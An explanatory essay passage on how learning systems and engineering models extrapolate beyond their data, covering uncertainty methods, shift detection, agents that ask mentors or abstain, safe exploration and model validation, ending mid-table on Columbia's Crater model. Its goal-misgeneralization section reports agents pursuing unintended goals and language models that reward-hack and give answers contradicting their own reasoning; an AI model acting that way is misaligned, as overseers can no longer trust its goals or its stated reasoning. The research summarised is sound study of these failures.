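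An agent can't use either default to decide what to do in a field whose record is short or mixed. Baetu's middle position seems right for such fields, though it doesn't specify how many successful checks an agent needs before it can trust a stand-in on a new question.

Bayesians and followers of Newton can agree on what to do after finding an exception, since a Bayesian can assign a high probability to a narrower claim and a low one to the original. They disagree about how confident to be before anyone has found one. In Herschel's day, Rule IV would have supported using the law for air at 500 atmospheres. A Bayesian would have given a range of possible volumes that widened with pressure. Whether that range would have included the true volume depends on which other laws the Bayesian had considered.

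## What do learning systems predict outside their data, and can they tell?

A machine-learning system's predictions in regions without data depend on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its learning method. Differences in inductive bias are a common source of model dependence.

### One curve, many continuations

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the curve y = x² between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. The table compares three types of network with two other common methods at x = 200, where the differences are easy to see.

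| Method | Behaviour beyond x = 3 | Prediction at x = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| True curve | keeps getting steeper | 40,000 |
| Decision tree | stays flat | 9 |
| Gaussian process, standard kernel | returns to its prior mean | 3 |
| Network with ReLU units | continues in a straight line | about 1,200 |
| Network with GELU units | approaches a straight line | about 1,100 |
| Network with sigmoid units | levels off | 20 to 23 |

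A decision tree divides the inputs into ranges with questions such as "is x above 2.9?" and predicts the average of the training values in each range. Every x above the highest threshold falls into the same range, so the prediction stays at about 9. Methods that combine many trees have the same limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) addresses this by putting a Gaussian process in each final range so that predictions can follow a local trend.

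A Gaussian process starts with a prior mean, the value it predicts before seeing any data, and a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. The standard kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length scale. When two points are three length scales apart, the correlation is about 0.01. Far from the data, the observations therefore have almost no influence, and the prediction returns to the prior mean. In the table, the prior mean is 3, the curve's average between −3 and 3. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that models with a constant prior mean drifted back to it as soon as they left the region of the data, while models whose prior mean came from nuclear physics showed no sign of this drift.

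A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the data. For example, a ReLU network trained on x² up to x = 3, where the slope is 6, predicts about 6x − 9 beyond that point, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.

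The same bias helps when it matches the true function. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network can extrapolate |x| almost perfectly, because the function is two straight pieces, as long as the training data include the corner between them. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks also extrapolate linear functions well if the data extend in every direction from the origin. The networks often failed when one input never varied in training, a case Ord calls hyperpolation. In their experiments with units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function correctly, but a four-layer network didn't, because stacking more of these units produces polynomials of higher degree.

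### Drift towards a constant

Networks that process images or text have thousands of inputs, and their predictions often move towards a constant as those inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this on eight data sets, with shifts such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. The constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

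Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. A trained layer responds strongly to patterns common in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants each layer adds. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

Layer normalisation helps to explain why some networks' predictions drift to a constant while others' grow without limit. This common step rescales the values in a layer to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without it, some training sets make predictions grow without limit.

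They also trained finite networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested the networks on larger proteins. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
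| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The scores on smaller proteins barely predicted which method would do best on larger ones. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that bounded predictions can be wrong, for example when a trend continues. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than an absurdly large number, because it arouses less suspicion.

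Large-scale pretraining doesn't remove these limits. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, could infer numerical functions from examples in the prompt. Their predictions followed the function within the training range but levelled off at fixed values outside it, whatever examples they received.

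TabPFN and TabICL are models pretrained on millions of artificial tables of data, and can make predictions from a new table without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested them on 14 data sets in which conditions changed. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. A version of TabPFN that other researchers had pretrained on artificial data with changing conditions didn't solve the problem, and was 1.4 points less accurate on average.

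### Choosing a kernel for phase transitions

An engineer can also try to give a method a better inductive bias. Vargas-Hernández and Krems (2019), in *Physical extrapolation of quantum observables by generalization with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to predict where a quantum system changes phase from data in one phase only. One of their examples is a simplified magnet that is magnetised only below a critical temperature T_c = 1.25. Its free energy at temperature T and magnetisation m is approximately

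f(T, m) = ½(1 − T_c/T)m² + (1/12)(T_c/T)³m⁴,

and the magnet settles at the m where f is lowest. Above T_c neither term can be negative, so the lowest point is at m = 0. Below T_c the first term is negative and the lowest points move away from zero. The magnetisation therefore starts to change suddenly at T_c, but the free energy changes smoothly, so a Gaussian process can follow it. Vargas-Hernández and Krems trained on 330 values of f at temperatures from 1.47 to 2.08, extended f to below 1.25, and found the m with the lowest predicted value.

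The standard kernel and one close relative gave the right magnetisation, while three other simple kernels gave wrong answers. The second example, a particle moving through a vibrating crystal lattice, was harder and needed a more complex kernel. The researchers started with the best simple kernel, tried adding or multiplying it by others, kept the best combination and repeated the process. They chose the kernel with the highest value of

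BIC = log p − ½k log n,

where p is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of parameters in the kernel and n is the number of observations. The second term penalises complexity.

The resulting model predicted both transitions that exact calculations had shown when it had data from one phase, and also located them accurately when it had data from two. Two or three rounds of the search were enough, and further rounds often made the predictions worse. Kernels assembled at random gave unphysical results at every level of complexity.

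A high BIC doesn't guarantee that the pattern continues beyond the data. In the magnet the pattern does continue, because one smooth formula covers both phases. The researchers expect the method to work for other second-order transitions. The freezing of water isn't one of these, because the volume jumps.

One way to check a prediction without data from the new region is to retrain the model on different data points and see whether the prediction changes. If it changes a lot, it is unreliable, but a prediction that stays the same could still contain an error that every version of the model shares.

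### Checking each step against an exact solution

In *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the temperature along a rod that starts at 20 °C and has one end suddenly raised to 80 °C. They measured time by the Fourier number, Fo = αt/L², where α is how readily heat spreads through the material, t is time and L is the rod's length. The networks learned from the interval between Fo = 0.001 and 0.009, then predicted earlier and later temperatures. The researchers compared each prediction with the exact solution before going further. Earlier temperatures are harder to predict because heat flow smooths out sharp differences that a backward prediction has to restore.

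The researchers tested a recurrent network, which processes the temperatures as a sequence, and a physics-informed network, whose training penalises violations of the heat equation. Both predicted poorly at times just before the training interval, so the researchers adapted them to the physics. They gave the recurrent network √Fo instead of Fo as input, because heat penetrates a distance proportional to √Fo. They also gave more weight to errors near the ends of the rod during training, and applied only part of the change from each prediction to the next. They gave the physics-informed network the logarithm of time as input and changed its output formula so that the temperatures at both ends were exactly right.

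The table gives R² for the networks before and after these changes. The last column is a baseline that uses the exact temperatures at the nearest edge of the training interval as its prediction. It was calculated for this report from the heat equation.

| Fo | Recurrent, before | Recurrent, after | Physics-informed, before | Physics-informed, after | Nearest edge repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
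| 0.00075 | – | 0.980 | – | 0.959 | 0.986 |
| 0.0009 | 0.818 | 0.983 | 0.604 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| 0.0091 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.99995 | 0.99998 |
| 0.012 | – | 0.985 | – | – | 0.985 |

The changes greatly improved both networks, but the targets are so close to the training data that simply repeating the nearest temperatures does about as well or better in most cases. The recurrent network did slightly better than this baseline at Fo = 0.0006, the earliest time in the study (0.964 against 0.953). The study is therefore good evidence that a poor choice of inputs can ruin an extrapolation, but it only weakly supports the idea that the improved networks can extrapolate far.

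Besides the training data, the physics-informed network was given the heat equation at times before Fo = 0.001 and the rod's starting temperature. Together with the temperatures at the rod's ends, these determine the whole solution, so the network was partly solving a known equation. Yadav and colleagues also describe adjusting their settings until predictions matched the exact solution, which an engineer can't do when that solution is unknown.

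### Gaussian-process variance

Most of these methods return a number even when the input is far outside the data. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) found that models in several social applications often extrapolate without notice. An agent would get some warning if each prediction came with an interval that widened when the prediction was less reliable.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 ways of producing such intervals on seven engineering data sets. A method's 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, and the share that actually do is the method's coverage. The hardest tests used conditions with little or no precedent in the training data. In one, models trained only on concrete up to 28 days old predicted the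 strength of older concrete.

A Gaussian process calculates its own uncertainty. The variance of its prediction for the underlying function at a new point x* is

k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*.

The first term is the prior variance. The second is the reduction due to the data, where k* holds the covariances between the new point and the observations, K holds those among the observations, and σₙ² is the noise variance. With a standard kernel, k* approaches zero far from the data, so the variance rises and levels off at the prior variance.

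This works only if the kernel and the prior variance also suit the new region. For x between −3 and 3, x² has a standard deviation of about 2.7. If the agent uses that as the prior standard deviation, the 95% interval far from the data is 3 ± 5.3, or about −2 to 8, but x² is already 36 at x = 6.

Lawal and colleagues found that Gaussian processes sometimes achieved full coverage only because their intervals were twice as wide as the range of values in the data set. Choosing the kernel from the training data raised or lowered coverage in the hard tests by up to 0.47. In the nuclear study, by contrast, models with a physics-based mean were both precise and well calibrated.

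### Disagreement among an ensemble

Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This assumes that their predictions diverge where they have no data. But ReLU networks trained on x² all continue beyond their data with a slope of about 6, so they can agree on roughly 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. Rocha and colleagues compared disagreement with error on a function that falls with the square of distance from a centre. At distances outside the training data, the disagreement was only 9% as large as the error.

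Ensembles did somewhat better in the engineering tests. Lawal and colleagues found that they tended to rank predictions correctly from more to less reliable, but that their intervals were too narrow. An agent could therefore use disagreement among an ensemble's members to choose which predictions to check first, but shouldn't rely on the intervals to judge how large the errors could be.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that a question can be answerable even when it is far from the data. They used the function sin(x² + y²), which repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π. A program that searched through formulas found it from data near the centre. Once an agent has the formula, the training data determine the answers at 56.3% of the more distant test points, because the function had already taken those values closer in. These points were on average farther from the data than the rest, and the ensemble's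 predictions for them differed more.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that distance and disagreement rank the points backwards. This is true for an agent that has found the formula, but the ensemble hadn't found it. Its errors were about equally large on both groups, so a warning about all the distant points would have been correct for its own predictions. The formula search also needed sine among its building blocks. Without sine, it returned a wrong formula, and the only sign of the error was a much poorer fit to the training data.

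### Distribution-shift detectors

A shift detector compares a batch of new inputs with the old ones, for example by measuring distance or the model's confidence, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The agent doesn't need the correct answers for the new inputs, but to use the alarm as a warning of errors, it has to assume that unusual inputs are the ones the model gets wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. In a data set on adult incomes, the new cases were easier and accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm almost every time. A shift does harm by moving cases into regions where the model makes mistakes, and unlabelled inputs don't show where those regions are. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no detector of this kind can track harm perfectly.

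Their own detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a few labelled old cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and errors on the old cases stay high. The model can more easily meet both aims when the new cases are different, so CALD flags the batch if errors on the old cases are unusually low.

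With TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the seven shifts that reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and 71% in the seventh. It raised false alarms almost always in two of the seven less harmful shifts and rarely in two others. The researchers chose a setting using data from the shifts, which an agent wouldn't have in advance, but a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

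Detectors can also fail to raise an alarm when they should. Lawal and colleagues trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from a low-cost roadside sensor, then tested them on data from December onwards. For each input, at most 1.6% of the new readings fell outside the earlier range. But because of cold weather and sensor ageing, the same readings now corresponded to different carbon monoxide levels. An agent can discover this change only by comparing some of the new readings with those from a reference instrument.

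### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals from a model's errors on calibration cases, which the model didn't train on. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases. If a new case is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. Extending the prediction by that calibration error in both directions gives a 95% interval, even if the model is poor.

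The guarantee fails when new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones, for example when the calibration data come from young concrete and the new cases from old concrete. In the study by Lawal and colleagues, conformal methods had coverage of at least 94.6% on every data set when conditions stayed the same. In the hard tests, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval, including the conformal ones. Intervals from decision trees, for instance, stop widening beyond the training range, where the predictions also stay flat.

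The twelfth method was weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. If the calibration cases can't support a finite interval, it returns an infinite one, which is the same as giving no answer. It did this for 98% of the cases in the five data sets where new inputs were beyond the training range. That was usually the right response, but the few finite intervals weren't always reliable. In the concrete data set, they contained the true strength only 67% of the time.

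The weights depend only on the inputs, so the method can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The ageing roadside sensor's new readings were similar enough to earlier ones that the method still returned finite intervals, but the guarantee no longer applied.

Better tuning didn't solve the problem either. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method using only the original data, as an engineer would have to. The improvements carried over to new cases from the same conditions and to mild shifts, but in the hard tests, the correlation between improvement on the original data and actual improvement was only 0.04. None of the 11 methods was consistently better than the others in those tests, so an engineer would need at least a few measurements from the new conditions to choose between them.

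## When should a learning agent act, ask or hold back?

Measurements from the new conditions take time and money, and an agent often has to decide without them. It can act on the extrapolated conclusion, spend time or money on a test or advice, or choose something it knows to be safe, such as leaving things as they are.

Suppose a conclusion has a 90% chance of being right. Acting on it gains 1 if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. Checking first loses 0.2 but shows for certain whether the conclusion is right. Holding back is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average. Checking first is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, because the agent then acts only if the conclusion is right. If the agent could reverse a mistake and lose only 1, acting at once would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than checking first.

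| Option | Mistake costs 20 | Mistake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| Check first | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for a mistake is 20, the agent should skip the check only if it is more than 99% sure. If no check is available, it should act only if it is more than about 95% sure. Such confidence is hard to justify far from the data, where the 95% intervals that Lawal and colleagues tested missed the true value much too often.

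### Asking a mentor

Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how agents should behave in unfamiliar situations. Plaut argues that training can't cover everything an agent will meet, and that training data can't always settle what to do in a new situation. For instance, a robot that learned to make coffee on empty worktops can't tell whether knocking over a vase is acceptable. People also can't supervise every agent all the time. Plaut therefore wants agents to detect unfamiliar situations themselves, then ask for help or do something safe. In one test, Plaut and co-workers told language-model agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03.

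The agenda also includes mathematical work on irreparable mistakes. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of action and make up for early mistakes later, which doesn't work if a mistake is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that makes T decisions in a row, each time either choosing an action itself or asking a mentor to demonstrate what to do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each decision, and the aim is to bring this overall chance close to the mentor's.

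To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's choice there. The main assumption, called local generalization, is that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

If situation x′ is similar to x, copying what the mentor did in x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x.

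This assumption isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if an agent asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even with a perfectly safe mentor. In their example, the situations form many small groups, and knowing the safe action in one group doesn't help with the next. The agent has to guess in most groups, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

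The agent can succeed if it also knows a family of rules that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples. Then both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of decisions on which it needs to ask approach zero as T grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this result to agents that also seek rewards and whose actions affect which situations they face next. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever the current situation is more than a distance ε from every recorded situation in which the mentor took the predicted action. If it doesn't ask and the prediction is wrong, the mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk. A smaller ε is safer but requires more questions, because it takes about (1/ε)ⁿ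 points spaced ε apart to cover an n-dimensional space.

Over T decisions, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The number of questions has a similar limit. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall and the rate of asking approach zero, but very slowly when n is large. Over a million decisions, the random questions alone account for about 3% of decisions if n = 1, 53% if n = 10 and 93% if n = 100.

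The researchers say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent must measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too.

### Holding back without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask. It can act, which gains at most 1 but could lose any amount, or abstain, which gains and loses nothing. Acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and the value of acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

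The agent sets a trusted region around the familiar situation with a radius of ln T, or about 14 for a million decisions, and divides it into small cells. Within each cell it acts until the results show that acting there does harm on average. Outside the region it always abstains, so that it learns only from mistakes it can recover from. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best choices approaches zero. To set up the cells and the test for harm, the agent must know L and how noisy the results are.

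### Safe exploration

An agent can also expand its trusted region as it learns. SafeOpt, a method for tuning the settings of robots and other machines, starts with a few settings that engineers know to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to measurements of a safety margin, which must stay at or above zero, and calculates a lower confidence bound for the margin at each setting. It permits a new setting only if the margin would still be at or above zero after falling as steeply as possible from the lower bound at a setting it already permits. It then tests a permitted setting that might perform best or allow the region to grow, and repeats the process. Flight-test teams also widen the permitted range in stages.

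Suppose the lower bound on the margin is 1.2 at setting 5, and the margin can fall by at most 2 per unit. Every setting up to 5.6 is then safe. If a measurement at 5.6 raises the lower bound there to 0.8, the safe region can grow to 6.0.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, with high probability, every setting tested in this way is safe. The proof requires a limit on how steep the function is, noise without very large outliers, and a limit on the function's norm. The norm measures how much the function varies, as defined by the chosen kernel. The agent needs to know an upper limit on the norm because the confidence bounds depend on it.

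If the assumed limits are too low, the agent may test unsafe settings. In the example, if the margin could really fall by 4 per unit, it might be as low as −1.2 at 5.6. If the agent instead allowed for a fall of 12 per unit, it could move only 0.1 at a time. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that an assumed norm that is too low can easily lead to safety violations, while one that is much too high can leave the method with no new settings it may test.

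According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers can't currently derive the value from what they typically know about a machine, and earlier implementations replaced the proven confidence bounds with rules of thumb. The paper recommends a variant, LoSBO, that relies only on limits on the noise and the steepness. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the steepness is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It estimates the norm from data, deliberately aiming too high, and proves that the resulting method is safe. This is more practical, but the data come only from settings the agent has been allowed to test, so the estimate still relies on assumptions about the rest.

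### Goal misgeneralization

All these methods assume the agent is pursuing the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. This can happen even if every reward in training was correct, because two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. The choice between them is a form of model dependence.

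The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the old location (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places.

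The agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it mostly asked after reaching the far wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better. Asking when a detector flagged unusual images or internal states did no better than asking at random.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two more systems on the changed levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the original agent's internal state asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. This suggests that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. The agent could have little uncertainty about how to run and jump to the wall, so its uncertainty about actions gave no warning that the wall was the wrong goal.

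Even clear evidence of failure may not make an agent change its behaviour. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it could observe its penalties. An agent can also wrongly learn to treat asking questions as the goal. A language model saw ten examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When it was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?"

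Newer experiments show that unintended goals can be consistent and lasting. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects. They fitted a single score to each object, and for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Goals from a first stage of training often persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

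In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right, while the same model trained on shuffled options got 82% right. Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong option on 66% of the problems even though its written reasoning supported the correct answer, as judged by another language model. A stricter check of the numbers in the reasoning put this figure at 19%. Larger Qwen models were mostly unaffected. Further training on shuffled options helped, but some models still favoured A on questions about other subjects.

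An agent is more likely to catch this kind of error if it considers several goals that fit its training and checks when they require different actions. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" require different actions once the coin has moved. But an agent that doesn't represent the coin can't consider the first goal. More varied training can also help. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on short games in which monsters were almost always present, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on longer games, which included periods without monsters, switched to collecting apples as intended.

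### The case against caution

Holding back can mean missing large benefits. If Liaw and Plaut's agent faces a million decisions and holds back on the tenth that fall outside its trusted region, it misses a total gain of 100,000 if acting would have gained 1 each time. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss approaches zero if every situation is far from the familiar one, because acting could be disastrous and abstaining forever could miss every benefit.

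An agent that holds back also gets no data about what acting would have done, so it may never learn that it could have acted safely. Suppose that in the opening example no check is available, but the agent would use the conclusion three times, stopping after one failure. Trying it is then worth 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7, compared with 0 for never trying it. The more often an agent could use a conclusion, the stronger the case for trying it, as long as a failure doesn't prevent the agent from continuing.

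Advice may not be reliable either, since advisers in new conditions are often extrapolating too. If an adviser in the opening example is right 80% of the time, whether or not the conclusion is true, following the advice is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 = 0.12. If the adviser is right less than about 76% of the time, it is better to hold back. Advice may be worth even less if the adviser learned from the same data as the agent, because the adviser may then approve the conclusions the agent gets wrong. If the adviser approves everything, the agent always acts after asking, which is worth −1.3, including the 0.2 lost by asking.

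The fallback may itself be unsafe in new conditions. For example, stopping is usually safe for a driverless car, but not on a railway crossing. An agent should compare the risks of waiting with those of acting and, if it holds back, look for a test that uses few resources and risks only a small loss.

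## How can engineers test a prediction about untested conditions?

Sometimes no small test is available. Engineers can't load a bridge before they build it, or send a damaged spacecraft through the atmosphere to see if it survives. They rely on a computer model instead, and usually check it by comparing its output with measurements. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that agreement shows only that the model can predict the measured quantities under the conditions tested. But the decision depends on a different quantity or different conditions, which engineers have to predict because they have no measurements of them.

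Validation means checking whether a model represents reality well enough for a stated use, so a model can be valid for one prediction and not for another. Newton's physics, for example, is accurate enough to design a bridge but not to predict the finest details of Mercury's orbit.

### Reliable theory with weaker parts

Most engineering models combine a well-established theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable formulas that come from approximations or from fitting data. Oliver and colleagues call this a composite model and the less reliable formulas embedded models. In their approach, engineers can use the whole model beyond the data, but can use each embedded model only within the range where they have calibrated and tested it.

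A prediction can extrapolate even when a formula used to make it only interpolates, because the two have different inputs. Suppose engineers have tested a type of steel until it stretched by 0.1% of its length, and want to build a tower taller than any before it. Their prediction for the tower extrapolates in height, but the formula for the steel depends on how far the steel stretches and how warm it is, not on the tower's height. If the engineers calculate that no part will stretch by more than 0.08%, the formula for the steel is only interpolating.

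The formula may still be slightly wrong, and engineers need to know how much this affects the prediction. They commonly compare the model's output with measurements and add a correction to the output. If they have measured only how far a structure bends, they can correct the model's predictions of bending but not of the load at which the structure breaks.

Oliver and colleagues put the error term inside the model instead. They write the reliable theory as

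R(u, τ; r) = 0,

where u is the state of the system, r describes the situation and τ is something the theory needs but doesn't supply, such as the force in the stretched steel. The embedded model gives an estimate τₘ, and a random term εₘ represents its error:

τ ≈ τₘ + εₘ.

The measured quantity and the one the engineers want to predict both depend on τ, so whatever they learn about εₘ from the measurements also applies to the prediction.

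### Calibration, validation and predictive assessment

Engineers first calibrate the embedded models, using measurements and Bayes' rule to estimate their unknown parameters and the size of their errors.

In the second step, which Oliver and colleagues call validation in a narrower sense, the engineers check whether each measurement is plausible under the calibrated model. They score it by roughly the probability that the model assigns to outcomes less likely than the one observed, and a score below 0.05 or 0.01 counts as a failure. A model can fail even on the data used to calibrate it, because calibration only brings it as close to the data as its form allows. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a model with very wide error terms would pass with almost any data.

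In the third step, predictive assessment, engineers check whether the first two steps tested what the prediction depends on. If the prediction is sensitive to a parameter that hardly affects the measurements, the measurements provide little evidence about whether the prediction is right. This is a problem if the parameter is the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, but not if it is the speed of light. Engineers also check that each embedded model stays within its tested range.

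Tests on simple samples are cheap and precise, so they are best for calibration. But they can miss effects that appear only when a system's parts interact. Engineers also need some tests on systems close to the real one, although these cost more and give fewer, noisier measurements.

### A mass on a spring

Oliver and colleagues tried the method on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows movement. They had position measurements for masses of 1 and 2 units and wanted to predict the top speed of a mass of 5 units released from position 4. The reliable theory is Newton's second law. In the embedded models, the spring pulls back with a force of k times the position, and the damper resists with a force of c times the speed. The imagined engineer doesn't know that the fluid in the simulated damper warms up as the mass moves, so c changes over time.

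They considered three engineers with different background knowledge:

- The first believes that both formulas are exact. The data for the mass of 1 give k ≈ 2.95, close to the true value of 3, and c ≈ 0.8. The fit looks good, but several measurements score about one in a million or less, because the misses are too large for measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The engineer has to reject the model before going anywhere near the new mass.
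- The second knows that the damper formula is wrong but not why. This engineer can let c vary randomly to cover the misses, but has no reason to expect the same variation with a mass of 5. Oliver and colleagues conclude that no result from the existing data would justify the extrapolation.
- The third has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the damper should stay cooler and c should vary less. An error term fitted to the mass of 1 should then be too wide for the mass of 5, which is the safer direction.

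The third engineer's model passed. No measurement for the mass of 1 scored below about 0.4, and the scores were similar for the mass of 2, which the calibration had not used. To check the explanation, Oliver and colleagues fitted the model separately to the mass of 2. The standard deviation of c fell from 0.041 to 0.023, as the explanation implied. The true top speed for the mass of 5 was well within the predicted range.

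The second and third engineers have the same equations and data, but only the third has a reason to expect the error to shrink. Mill drew this distinction between an empirical law and a law whose cause is known.

The example is weak evidence for the method, though. The measurements show that c varies less for a mass of 2 than for a mass of 1, but the claim that this continues up to a mass of 5 rests on the argument about heat. The top speed was also easy to predict, because it hardly depends on the damper. With k = 3, raising a constant c from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers the top speed only from 2.66 to 2.57.

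The method also can't reveal an effect that nobody has thought of. If the measurements aren't sensitive to such an effect, the model will pass every check and the predictive assessment. The same is true if the theory assumed to be reliable is wrong. Tests on the real system offer the best chance of finding such errors. Oliver and colleagues also note that there is no general recipe for choosing the form of an error term, and that for many embedded models nobody has worked out which inputs define the tested range.

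### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, 81 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to estimate whether it could return safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how they used Crater, a formula for the depth of the hole that debris makes in the tiles protecting the shuttle from heat:

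p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the strength and density of the tile. The formula started as a 1966 equation for tiny meteoroids, and engineers later adjusted it to match tests with small projectiles.

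| Input | Tested or approved range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
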